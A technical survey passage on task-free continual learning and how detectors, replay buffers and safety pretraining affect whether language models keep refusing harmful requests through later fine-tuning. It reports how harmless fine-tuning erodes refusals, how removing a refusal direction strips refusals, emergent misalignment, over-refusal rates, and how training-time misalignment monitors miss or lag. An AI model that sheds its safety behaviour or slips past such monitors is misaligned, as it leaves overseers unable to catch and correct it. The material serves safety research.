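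The program can't compute importance on the finished task's data, because the stream doesn't label which data those were. The last few examples would be a poor substitute, since neighboring examples in a stream resemble each other. Aljundi and colleagues therefore keep a buffer of up to 100 hard examples. At every step, the program compares the new examples with those in the buffer and keeps the ones with the highest loss. The network also trains on the buffer, which makes its updates more stable.

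Adding up the importance weights, as the original method does, would make the penalty explode when updates are frequent. The program takes a cumulative average instead. If $\omega_k$ is the importance measured at plateau $k$,

$$\Omega^{(k)} = \frac{(k-1)\,\Omega^{(k-1)} + \omega_k}{k}.$$

Aljundi and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic problem with two regions of data, recognition of actors' faces from television series, and a robot learning to avoid collisions. In the synthetic problem, the buffer alone improved learning, but the network remembered the first region only when it also used the importance weights.

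### Adding an expert for unfamiliar data

Lee, Ha and colleagues (2020), in *A Neural Dirichlet Process Mixture Model for Task-Free Continual Learning*, returned to the question of how probable the data are. Their system, CN-DPM, consists of several experts. Each expert has a classifier, which gives the probability of a label $y$ for an input $x$, and a density model, which gives the probability of the input itself. For each new example, the program computes how responsible every expert is:

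$$\rho_k \propto N_k\,p_k(y \mid x)\,p_k(x), \qquad \rho_{\text{new}} \propto \alpha\,p_0(y \mid x)\,p_0(x).$$

$N_k$ is the number of examples assigned to expert $k$ so far, $p_0$ is the probability under an untrained expert, and $\alpha$ controls how readily the system adds experts. An untrained expert spreads its probability thinly over many kinds of data, so it gets the most responsibility only when the trained experts assign an example a very low probability. For example, if two trained experts have 900 and 100 examples, they might assign a new example probabilities of $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-5}$, while an untrained expert assigns it 0.01. With $\alpha = 1$, multiplying each trained expert's probability by its number of examples, and the untrained expert's by $\alpha$, gives 0.0009, 0.001 and 0.01, so the untrained expert gets 84% of the responsibility.

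A network can't learn much from one example, so the program first collects unfamiliar examples in a short-term memory. When the memory is full, the program pauses the stream, trains a new expert on the collected examples and empties the memory. This assumes that the examples belong with the same expert, which is usually true if similar data arrive close together.

CN-DPM matches each example to the expert that fits it, so it doesn't need to detect when a task ends. At test time, the density models determine how much weight each expert gets. A single network that learned to choose the expert would be simpler, but it would forget because it would itself be a classifier trained on a changing stream.

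### Updating the uncertainty at every step

Since Bayes' rule works for any split of the data, Zeno and colleagues applied it after every batch in Bayesian Gradient Descent (BGD). Their network stores two numbers per parameter, a mean $\mu_i$ and an uncertainty $\sigma_i$. At each step, the program draws several versions of the network,

$$\theta_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i\sigma_i,$$

with random $\varepsilon_i$ from a standard normal distribution. It then computes the gradient $g_i$ of the loss for each version and averages over them:

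$$\mu_i \leftarrow \mu_i - \eta\,\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_i],$$

$$\sigma_i \leftarrow \sigma_i\sqrt{1 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i\,\mathbb{E}[g_i\varepsilon_i]\right)^2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[g_i\varepsilon_i].$$

The factor $\sigma_i^2$ acts as a separate learning rate for each parameter, scaled by a general rate $\eta$. If the loss curves upward in $\theta_i$, a positive $\varepsilon_i$ tends to go with a positive gradient, so the average $\mathbb{E}[g_i\varepsilon_i]$ is positive and the uncertainty $\sigma_i$ shrinks. Parameters that matter to the loss therefore change more slowly.

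For a loss with constant curvature $h$, $1/\sigma_i^2$ grows by about $h$ per step. If two parameters start at $\sigma = 0.1$, so that $1/\sigma^2 = 100$, then after 1,000 steps $1/\sigma^2$ is about 100,000 for a parameter with curvature 100 and about 1,100 for one with curvature 1. The first parameter now moves roughly 90 times more slowly for the same gradient. The program has in effect computed importance weights without any signal that a task had ended. It requires twice the storage for parameters and several gradient computations per step.

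### Task-free methods in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods predate today's large language models, but the ideas remain in use. Online-LoRA, from 2025, freezes its current adapter and starts a new one when the loss levels off. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LargeMonitor*, object that such signals shift as the model trains, can require new thresholds for each dataset, and don't show why the data changed. Their system for image streams leaves detection to a separate, frozen vision model. It measures the similarity $C_t$ between each batch and a store of recent images, then accumulates any drop:

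$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + m - C_t - s\right).$$

Here $m$ is the usual similarity and $s$ is an allowance for noise. If $m = 0.90$, $s = 0.02$ and the new batches score 0.85, each batch adds 0.03 to the running total, and an alarm set at 0.10 goes off at the fourth. A second model then examines some of the images and classifies the change as new classes, a new domain, damaged data or a false alarm.

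Abrupt changes were easy to find, but on a benchmark with gradual changes in surroundings, only the largest vision model tested, with 6.7 billion parameters, made no detection errors. Knowing the task boundaries did not always help much. On CIFAR-100 with no stored examples, it raised one method's average accuracy during training from 68.2% to 69.9% but lowered its final accuracy from 64.7% to 63.1%.

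*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes FiUni, a method applied to language models of up to 8 billion parameters. FiUni estimates the Fisher information of each incoming batch on the original pretrained model and extracts its main directions. The similarity of two batches is roughly the share of these directions they have in common. For example, if each batch has eight directions, and six coincide while the other two are perpendicular to the rest, the similarity is 0.75. In one experiment, a batch reused an existing adapter if the similarity was at least 0.85, received a new adapter if it was below 0.65, and extended an existing adapter if it was in between. FiUni reuses or creates an adapter only after two consecutive batches give the same result.

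The table shows average accuracy after training on a sequence of 15 language tasks and on TRACE, a more varied sequence that includes code and math.

| Method | Task boundaries in training | 15 tasks, T5-Large | 15 tasks, Llama-3.1-8B | TRACE, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One LoRA adapter throughout | No | 4.2% | 65.9% | 28.2% |
| O-LoRA | Yes | 67.9% | 66.8% | 28.5% |
| One adapter with replay | Yes | 73.6% | 73.5% | 33.0% |
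| FiUni | No | 68.3% | 76.0% | 55.2% |

With Llama, FiUni beat methods that were given the task boundaries. Its lead on TRACE is so large that boundary detection alone probably doesn't explain it, especially since FiUni scored slightly below replay on TRACE with T5-Large. FiUni also departed from the official task list by keeping the same adapter when the stream moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews.

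In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) point out that a stream has no natural division into tasks. "Locomotion", "running" and "extending a leg" can be reasonable names for the same behavior. The experimenter therefore has to give a detector a criterion, and different criteria give different boundaries in the same stream, so a difference in boundaries isn't necessarily an error. In their experiments, dividing the same gradual change more finely altered which parts of it the network remembered.

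*TFGN* (2026) proposes a task-free method for the continued pretraining of language models. It rejects importance weights for this purpose because they use too much computation and require an explicit boundary. Computation is a serious concern for large models, but the claim about boundaries is too strong, because BGD works without a boundary and Aljundi and colleagues estimate one.

A language model may also be able to infer the task from its input through in-context learning, in which it learns a task from examples in the input without any change to its weights. In the 2026 talk *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan presented tests of the hypothesis that this ability reduces forgetting when the weights do change. If the model infers the current task more accurately, training can direct its updates at the weights that the task uses.

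A simple mixture shows how that could work. Suppose a model has separate parameters $\theta_k$ for each task and a belief $q_k$, based on the context, about which task is current. If all the tasks explain the correct answer equally well, the update to $\theta_k$ is proportional to $q_k$. When the model assigns 50% to coding and 50% to math, a coding example changes both sets of parameters equally. When it assigns 99% to coding and 1% to math, the same example barely changes the math parameters. Real models don't separate their parameters so neatly, but *Context Channel Capacity* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Split MNIST, where methods with no signal about the current task forgot a lot and those with a strong signal forgot nothing.

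Another proposal is to learn in context. Kang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, argue that this avoids catastrophic forgetting because the weights aren't updated. But tasks can still interfere with each other within one context. The theory in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) predicts more forgetting when a later task resembles an earlier one, and a longer context doesn't remove the effect.

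### How these detectors would treat refusal

A plateau detector measures the loss on the current data, and harmless data contain no refusals. Take one parameter on which refusing harmful chemistry requests depends. Its safe value is 0, and harmless chemistry questions pull it toward 1:

$$L_{\text{task}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - 1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{safe}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,\theta^2.$$

As plain training moves $\theta$ from 0 to 1, the task loss falls from 0.5 to 0 and the safety loss rises from 0 to 50. The detector triggers because the task loss is now low and steady. The program then moves the anchor to 1, and from then on the penalty keeps $\theta$ near 1, where the safety behavior has eroded.

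If the detector was already running during safety training, it would have found an earlier plateau there and set the right anchor. This would help at first, but at each new plateau the anchor moves and the cumulative average dilutes the older importance weights. After ten plateaus, the measurement from safety training counts for a tenth of the average.

The buffer of hard examples could make things worse. A model that has just finished safety training reliably refuses the harmful requests it was trained on, so those examples have low loss and the program drops them first. Their loss would rise if refusal later weakened, but by then they may no longer be in the buffer, and a stream with no harmful requests would not replace them. The program also uses this buffer to compute how important each weight is, so weights that matter only for refusal could end up with almost no protection.

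In CN-DPM, training a new expert doesn't change the old ones, although each old expert keeps learning from the examples assigned to it. But because a harmful coding request looks like code, the density models would probably send it to the coding expert, which may have trained only on helpful answers. More accurate task inference of the kind Chan describes has a similar limit. It might keep a coding example from interfering with math, but the example would still change the weights used for coding, including those used to refuse harmful coding requests.

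BGD has no trigger that could go off at the wrong time, yet it treats every new batch as evidence about all the parameters. Suppose that safety training has brought a parameter's $1/\sigma^2$ to 100,000 with a mean of 0, and that each later batch has curvature 1 and pulls toward 1. After $N$ such batches, with $\eta = 1$, the mean is about

$$\frac{N}{100{,}000 + N},$$

which reaches 0.5 after 100,000 batches. The uncertainty slows the loss of refusal without stopping it.

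No experiment seems to have tested these arguments directly by running one of these detectors on a language model and testing refusals each time the detector triggered. Some evidence does bear on parts of the argument.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and measured how far it moved along a "danger direction", the weight change produced by training on harmful answers. At first the model moved quickly, from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, and the score dropped below 1. If the task loss was flattening in this second phase, as is common when weights change more slowly, a plateau detector could have triggered during the collapse. The link to the loss is a guess, because Wang and colleagues tracked weights and safety rather than the task loss.

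Refusal can also weaken much faster than ordinary skills. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate from near zero to as much as 85.7%, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Late snapshots are also risky because the largest curvature of the refusal loss in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times higher after fine-tuning. A program that computed importance there only after the damage could therefore hold the weights more strongly to worse values.

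The closest thing to a direct test is a study of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) examined 468 checkpoints of four models and classed 217 as dangerous. A predictor based on training loss missed 47.0% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 15.9% of the safe ones. One based on the models' internal states missed 1.8% and wrongly flagged 2.0%. Training loss therefore gave some indication of danger, but far too little to rely on. The experiment didn't test lost refusals, since the researchers excluded refusals from the measure, and the loss predictor wasn't a plateau detector.

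### Triggers based on safety itself

A more direct trigger would be based on refusal measured during training. SafeAnchor runs a threshold test of this kind at the end of each domain, but a program could run one every few hundred steps without knowing where the domains end. The program would give the model a fixed set of harmful questions and act when too many answers were unsafe.

The drawbacks are computation and delay. A test with 200 questions every 100 steps means generating and judging 20,000 answers over 10,000 steps, and it would still detect only fairly large changes. If the attack success rate rose from 2% to 4%, a test would be expected to find eight unsafe answers instead of four, a difference that could easily be chance. With independent samples, each test would need almost 600 questions to put the two rates two standard errors apart. Frequent testing also produces false alarms,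 although a running total like the one in LargeMonitor would reduce them by requiring a persistent decline. And if 100 harmless examples can undo refusal, a model trained with a batch size of ten could stop refusing within ten steps, long before the next test.

Internal signals are cheaper because the model doesn't have to write an answer. *When Safety Routing Breaks* compares the scores for the first token of the answer,

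$$m(x) = \max_{t \in \mathcal{R}} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t(x),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ contains tokens that signal a refusal, $\mathcal{C}$ those that signal compliance, and $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$. A positive margin favors refusal. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal score still rose in the later layers, but the compliance score rose higher. A shrinking margin could give a warning while the model still refuses. *RefusalGuard* (2026) describes a related measure, which tracks whether the internal states for harmful requests are leaving the region associated with refusal.

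In an informal experiment with a small transformer and three random seeds, such a margin shrank smoothly, but refusal disappeared after 210, 300 and 2,000 steps. An alarm based on internal signals went off at step 60 in every run. That was early enough for refusal but too late for an ordinary skill, which had already declined by step 20.

Whether an alarm catches a loss of safety behavior depends on the signal it monitors. Cao and colleagues' classifier for harmful requests worked as well after fine-tuning as before, even in models that had begun to comply with those requests, so an alarm based on it would not have gone off. An alarm based on the size of the internal change could go off when behavior has barely changed. When Nghiem and colleagues trained Llama on harmless answers to questions about extreme sports, its internal states moved 72% as far as they did with dangerous answers, but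 almost none of its responses were misaligned.

Their monitor therefore uses seven directions in the model's internal state, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten steps, it feeds the model 115 neutral prompts, measures the shift along each direction, and uses the seven shifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers. In 24 dangerous training runs, the alarm came before the behavior crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterward in four. On average, it came 0.4 steps early. The monitor reduces the need for frequent behavioral tests but gives little advance warning.

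Most of the work comes before monitoring starts, because the predictor has to learn from training runs whose checkpoints researchers have already tested for misalignment. The predictor doesn't always transfer to other conditions. When Nghiem and colleagues switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning without recalibrating it, it missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed all of them before recalibration and 16.4% afterward. Recalibration didn't make it reliable for models that were misaligned from the start. So if a model keeps learning, its predictor may need recalibration just when the model's behavior has changed most.

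A safety alarm also requires a different response than a detected task switch does. When the loss reaches a plateau, the program saves the current model because it has learned something. When refusal falls, the program should not save the current model, and it needs an earlier snapshot or stored safety examples to repair it. The program can save both at the end of safety training, so a late alarm doesn't affect them, though the model may behave unsafely until it is repaired. The alarm can still miss failures in subjects its test questions don't cover.

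## Replay buffers that ignore task boundaries

A detector has to go off at roughly the right moment, because a late snapshot preserves damage. Experience replay makes the timing much less important. The program keeps a buffer $\mathcal{M}$ of earlier examples and mixes some of them into every batch, so the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right],$$

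where $\beta$ sets how much the old examples count. A network that trains on old and new data together can learn both, and replay imitates this with a small sample of the old data. The training step is the same whether or not the task has just changed.

Filling the buffer could still require task boundaries. For example, reserving 100 places for each task requires knowing when a new task begins. Buzzega and colleagues avoid this with *reservoir sampling*. A buffer of size $M$ stores the first $M$ examples. For each later example, the $n$-th in the stream, the program draws a random whole number from 1 to $n$. If the number is at most $M$, the new example replaces the one in that position. Otherwise, the program discards the new example.

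The new example therefore enters with probability $M/n$. An older example was in the buffer with probability $M/(n-1)$, and the chance that the new one replaces it is $1/n$. It is still there afterward with probability

$$\frac{M}{n-1}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{M}{n}.$$

Every example in the stream so far has the same chance of being in the buffer, and the program doesn't need the stream's length in advance.

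### Storing the network's outputs

A label gives only the right answer. The network's outputs also show how it ranked the wrong ones, for example that a certain 2 looks a little like a 3. Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores each example with the network's *logits* $z$, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities, and trains on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,z)\sim\mathcal{M}}\left[\|z - h_\theta(x)\|^2\right],$$

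where $h_\theta(x)$ are the current logits.

Earlier methods such as FDR recorded the network's outputs at the end of a task. DER records them when an example enters the buffer, which may be partway through a task. The buffer then contains outputs from many versions of the network, some only partly trained. Buzzega and colleagues found that this did not lower accuracy. They also built a test without clear boundaries, MNIST-360, in which the digits change abruptly while the images rotate gradually. DER did well on it against the few other methods that could run on it.

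Stored outputs can be misleading after an abrupt change, because they may still be heavily biased toward the previous task. DER++ therefore stores the correct label as well and adds the ordinary loss on it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}}(\theta) + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\|z - h_\theta(x)\|^2\right] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\left[\ell(\theta; x, y)\right].$$

Outputs from partly trained models are a more serious problem for refusal. Suppose a harmful request enters the buffer early in safety training, when the model gives refusal a score of 0 and compliance a score of 1. The model refuses with a probability of 27%, and DER will later pull it back toward that figure. DER++ also trains on the label "refuse". With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, the setting that Buzzega and colleagues found stable, the refusal probability for this example alone settles at about 40%, because the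 stored scores still pull against the label.

Safety versions of DER avoid this by using a fixed teacher. Alssum and colleagues, and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, stored the aligned model's outputs once, before any later training began. This brings back one task boundary, the end of safety training, which the developer already knows.

### Five safety examples in a buffer of 500

Reservoir sampling gives every example in the stream the same chance of being in the buffer, which is a problem when safety training is a small, early part of a long stream. For example, if a model with a 500-place buffer first trains on 10,000 safety examples, the buffer initially holds only safety examples, but their expected share shrinks as the model trains on other data.

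| Other examples since safety training | Average number of safety examples in the buffer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 250 |
| 90,000 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 |
| 10,000,000 | about 0.5 |

After a million other examples, the buffer contains an average of $500 \times 10{,}000 / 1{,}010{,}000$, or 4.95, safety examples. If each training step replays 16 examples from the buffer, only about one step in seven includes a safety example. After ten million, the buffer has a 61% chance of containing none. The method is working as intended, since safety examples by then make up only 0.1% of everything the model has seen.

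The obvious remedy is to reserve the 500 places for safety examples and never overwrite them. This requires no task labels and works the same way whether the current data are code, math or a mixture. But the program has to identify which examples concern safety. This is easy for the original safety data, which the developer collected for that purpose, but hard for later examples like the office tasks of Zhou and colleagues, in which no single screen revealed the harm. A protected buffer is therefore likely to contain only examples that somebody deliberately put there.

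### Stored answers or stored outputs

Replay can train a model to give the stored answers, as in experience replay (ER), or to reproduce the aligned model's outputs, as in DER. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested the two methods separately with Mistral and Llama on code, German summaries and science questions. Their protected buffer had 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that look harmful, with helpful answers. They included only requests that the original model handled correctly. Each pass over the current task's 5,000 examples also included all 500 buffer examples, so about one training example in 11 came from the buffer.

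The loss had the same form as in DER++, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each set to 0 or 1. Setting only $\beta$ to 1 gives ER, setting only $\alpha$ to 1 gives DER, and setting both to 1 gives DER++. With both at 0, the model trains on the task alone.

Plain training weakened safety in all six task orders. The mean attack success rate (ASR) rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The researchers then split 5,000 coding examples into three portions and trained on them in sequence. The ASR rose by 17.5 points for Mistral and 22.9 points for Llama. Safety therefore weakened without any switch between later tasks, although the aligned models still had to switch to code at the start. A method that updates its protection only at switches between later tasks would never have updated it here.

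The next table compares the methods on the three task orders that the researchers tested with every method. OR-Bench-hard is a much harder test of over-refusal than XSTest.

| Model and training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Mistral, plain | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Mistral, ER | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| Mistral, DER | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
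| Mistral, DER++ | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama, original | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama, plain | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama, ER | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| Llama, DER | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| Llama, DER++ | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

ER almost eliminated compliance with harmful requests, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the hard harmless ones. DER kept both models close to their original behavior, including its faults. Llama, for example, still refused about three quarters of the hard harmless requests, although plain training had mostly removed this over-refusal. For Llama, DER++ looks like the best compromise, since it matched ER's low ASR with less than half the over-refusal on XSTest.

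The stored answers and the distillation term partly work against each other. Adding stored answers to plain training lowered Mistral's ASR by 68.6 points, but adding them to DER lowered it by only 39.6. This makes sense because the original model's outputs on the buffer differ from the stored refusals, even for requests it refused, and the distillation term penalizes moving away from those outputs.

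A buffer with more harmless examples can reduce over-refusal. In two of the task orders, the researchers filled Mistral's DER++ buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, keeping the total at 500. Over-refusal on OR-Bench-hard fell by 11 and 15 points, while the ASR rose by 6 points and 1 point. None of the replay methods reduced task performance much. Mistral's average score for code completion, for example, stayed between 53.2 and 54.1 under every kind of training.

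Tests on other harmful requests gave similar results, except that on the toxic part of OR-Bench, Llama's ASR with DER++ was 4.7% across all six orders, slightly above the original 4.1%. All the harmful prompts were fixed, so the results don't show how the models would respond to attacks adapted to them. The researchers also tested only one buffer size, so it's unclear how few examples would be enough.

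### The refusal direction

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also examined how the training changed the models' internal states. For each model, they computed a *refusal direction*, the difference between its average internal state on harmful requests and on harmless ones. They measured the cosine between this direction before and after training. A cosine of 1 means the direction did not rotate.

For Mistral, the cosine was 0.976 with DER, 0.737 with plain training and 0.718 with ER. The refusal direction rotated about equally far in the last two models, although one complied with 69.6% of harmful requests and the other with 1.0%. An alarm triggered by this rotation would therefore not distinguish between them.

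The researchers next removed each model's own refusal direction from its internal states. This eliminated 69% of refusals in the original Llama, 71% after DER, and only 6% after ER. ER therefore seems to have taught Llama to refuse in a way that depends much less on this direction, at least at the layer where they measured it. Its refusals could depend on another direction or layer instead. Developers therefore can't tell whether a method has made a model safer by checking whether it preserved the original refusal mechanism.

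### What the stored refusals should look like

ER trains the model directly on the stored answers, so their wording may affect how long the model retains what it learns from them. Many models refuse in nearly identical words. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 1,000 harmful requests, and half of the answers began with the same four words. They argue that a fixed refusal is easy to learn and easy to overwrite because it has little to do with the request or with how the model normally writes.

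The size of the gradient for the same four harmful requests depended on the target answer. It was 58.6 for a fixed refusal, 54.4 for an unrelated fixed sentence and 7.3 for natural answers that explained why the particular request was harmful. By this measure, learning the fixed refusal was much like learning an arbitrary string.

The next experiment tested retention. After safety training with blunt refusals, Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test requests, which rose to 86.5% after further training on harmless data. With natural answers as targets, the rate rose from 10.5% to 70.1%. The natural answers helped at both stages but fell far short of preventing the loss. They might be more useful in a replay buffer, where the model would see them throughout later training, but this experiment did not test that.

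### Safety examples in every training set

Replaying a protected buffer means mixing safety data into whatever the model is trained on next. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, fine-tuning base models on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples. Harmfulness began to fall with the first 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. With 2,000, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA wrongly refused more than half of 50 harmless test prompts that resembled harmful ones. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly changed, so they would not have revealed these wrongful refusals.

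The share of safety data in training doesn't reliably predict how much safety a model retains. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's buffer made up about 9% of the training data, and ER kept the ASR near 1%. In the SafeAnchor experiments, a model that trained on 10% safety data in every domain still lost about 40 points of its safety score. Part of the difference may be that this score also covered truthfulness and social bias, which refusal examples do little to rehearse. The choice of examples matters too. *DataRx* (2026) reports that mixing in safety examples at random gives highly inconsistent results, and concludes that the main question is which examples give the model a useful correction.

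The original safety data are sometimes unavailable because developers seldom publish them. *GR-SAP* (2026) replaces them by sampling suitable prompts and recording the aligned model's responses. In effect, this copies behavior from a fixed teacher, as DER does, but as text. It should have a similar limit, because if the model complies with some of the harmful prompts, those responses go into the training data unless somebody filters them out.

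Replay uses computation that could go to new material, but small amounts seem worth it. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-type models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. Spending computation on a low rate of replay worked better than spending it on a larger model, but a high rate worked worse. They measured ordinary language learning, so the best replay rate for safety could be different.

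### Safety data in pretraining

If safety examples can be included in all later training, they could also be included from the start. Safety would then be taught throughout training, not as a single earlier task that later data could overwrite.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues went furthest in this direction in *Safety Pretraining* (2025). They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens, and had another model rewrite harmful web text with an explanation of the risks instead of deleting it. They turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses, then turned those conversations into educational articles about why the requests were wrong. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful text. When the finished model writes an answer, a search procedure can use the tag to drop continuations likely to become harmful.

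To test retention, the models received the same kind of instruction training, including safety examples, and were then fine-tuned on math problems. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) after the math fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | ASR after math fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web data | 43.8% |
| All levels, with harmful text rewritten | 33.6% |
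| Also refusal conversations | 25.1% |
| Also moral education | 20.0% |
| Full system with warning tags | 8.4% |

Before the math training, all the models had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero, so a test at that stage would have missed the differences between them. Removing harmful text made the result worse, possibly because a model that was never trained on such material doesn't learn how to respond to it. The lowest ASR depends partly on the search procedure. Without that procedure, the safer data roughly halved the ASR.

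Still, the models in this experiment learned about safety in pretraining and then went through a separate safety phase. The experiment shows that early safety data can make the effects of that phase last longer, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the phase can be removed.

Introducing safety data earlier in pretraining isn't always better. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of data but introduced it at the start, after 20% or after 60% of pretraining. Until then, the model saw only safe text. Starting after about 20% gave the best safety after math fine-tuning with ordinary text generation, but starting immediately was best with the search procedure. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate timing. But if only quantity mattered, the earliest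 start should have been best in both cases.

A related method teaches a model how AI systems behave. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) added synthetic stories and articles about AIs that act well in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1% of the pretraining data. In multiple-choice scenarios, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on these documents made misaligned choices 9% of the time, and a model trained without them did so 34% of the time. Adding such documents only in the last 1% of base-model training worked nearly as well, with 15.2% misaligned choices against 13.2% when they appeared throughout. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

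The benefit may also be limited to situations like those in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the method on a model about the size of o4-mini, which then went through reasoning training without safety data. The model still chose better actions on questions similar to the documents, but in more realistic tests of agents, its average score was about the same as that of a model trained without the documents.

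### Can a model do without a later safety phase?

The closest test is in *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which adds a stage between pretraining and post-training. For both math problems and harmful requests, a base model writes a short analysis of the prompt, covering the goal, relevant knowledge, possible consequences and best response. It then trains on the accepted material from both. About a quarter of the prompts are unsafe. Afterward, the model is fine-tuned on about 10,000 examples, which in one version include no safety data.

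The researchers compared this with smaller amounts of the two earlier kinds of data, about 2.7 billion tokens from Maini and colleagues and 1.3 billion from Tice and colleagues. The figures are average ASRs for two sizes of Qwen3.

| Safety data before fine-tuning | 4B, half safety data | 4B, general data only | 8B, half safety data | 8B, general data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
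| From Maini and colleagues | 7.7% | 17.3% | 5.0% | 15.9% |
| From Tice and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

Mid-trained models were almost as safe after fine-tuning on general data as after fine-tuning on a balanced mixture. The advantage from the other two kinds of early data disappeared when fine-tuning contained no safety examples. Reinforcement learning on general prompts gave similar results for the 4B model. Leaving out the safety prompts and rewards reduced safety by 13.2 points in the ordinary version and by 1.4 points in the mid-trained version.

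The fine-tuning data may have made retention easier than it would be for a customer's model. Each mid-trained model wrote its own fine-tuning examples, with reasoning that followed the same plan as in mid-training. So even training on answers to harmless questions could reinforce the habit of considering the user's intent and the consequences. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the examples instead, the mid-trained 4B model's average ASR across all data mixtures was 9.4%, compared with 5.9% when it wrote its own. The 4B models without mid-training averaged 11.4% with their own examples and 26.2% with Claude's.

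So a model can keep much of its safety without a later safety phase, at least through a fairly short round of fine-tuning. But mid-training is itself a stage with a known end, and no experiment here tested whether its effect survives dozens of later tasks. Changing the early data also requires repeating expensive training. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) points out that safety pretraining is tied to one model and proposes using distillation to transfer the behavior to other models.

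### Skills learned after the buffer was filled

A protected buffer can keep old refusals for as long as training lasts, but it cannot include harmful chemistry requests that nobody has written. In the earlier two-parameter example, the old safety loss was exactly quadratic, so replaying the old safety examples at equal weight has the same effect as the EWC penalty. The second parameter again stops at 0.5, and the loss on harmful chemistry requests is still 12.5.

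Now add harmful chemistry requests with refusals to the buffer, at a tenth of the weight. The second parameter minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_2 - 1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_2^2 + 0.1\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100\,\theta_2^2,$$

which gives $\theta_2 = 1/12$. The loss on harmful chemistry requests falls from 12.5 to about 0.35, but the loss on the harmless chemistry task rises from 0.62 to 0.91. The conflict is this sharp because the example has only one parameter for both. A large network has more room to learn chemistry and refuse the harmful part of it.

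General safety data don't always preserve safe behavior. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning on well-behaved examples about research made four models behave worse in privacy-sensitive situations. Adding general safety data did not reliably help, even when safety examples outnumbered task examples four to one. The form of the requests in the safety data also matters. Bianchi and colleagues found that models trained to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, complied with harmful instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking in, more often than models trained to refuse such instructions.

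Some training seems to generalize further. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the trained domains. Another way to extend the training is to explain the principles first. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) had models read documents about their intended behavior before alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training then adopted different values depending on which documents they had read. A buffer could likewise include explanations that apply to many subjects along with individual refusals. Whether these would protect a skill the model learns much later is untested.

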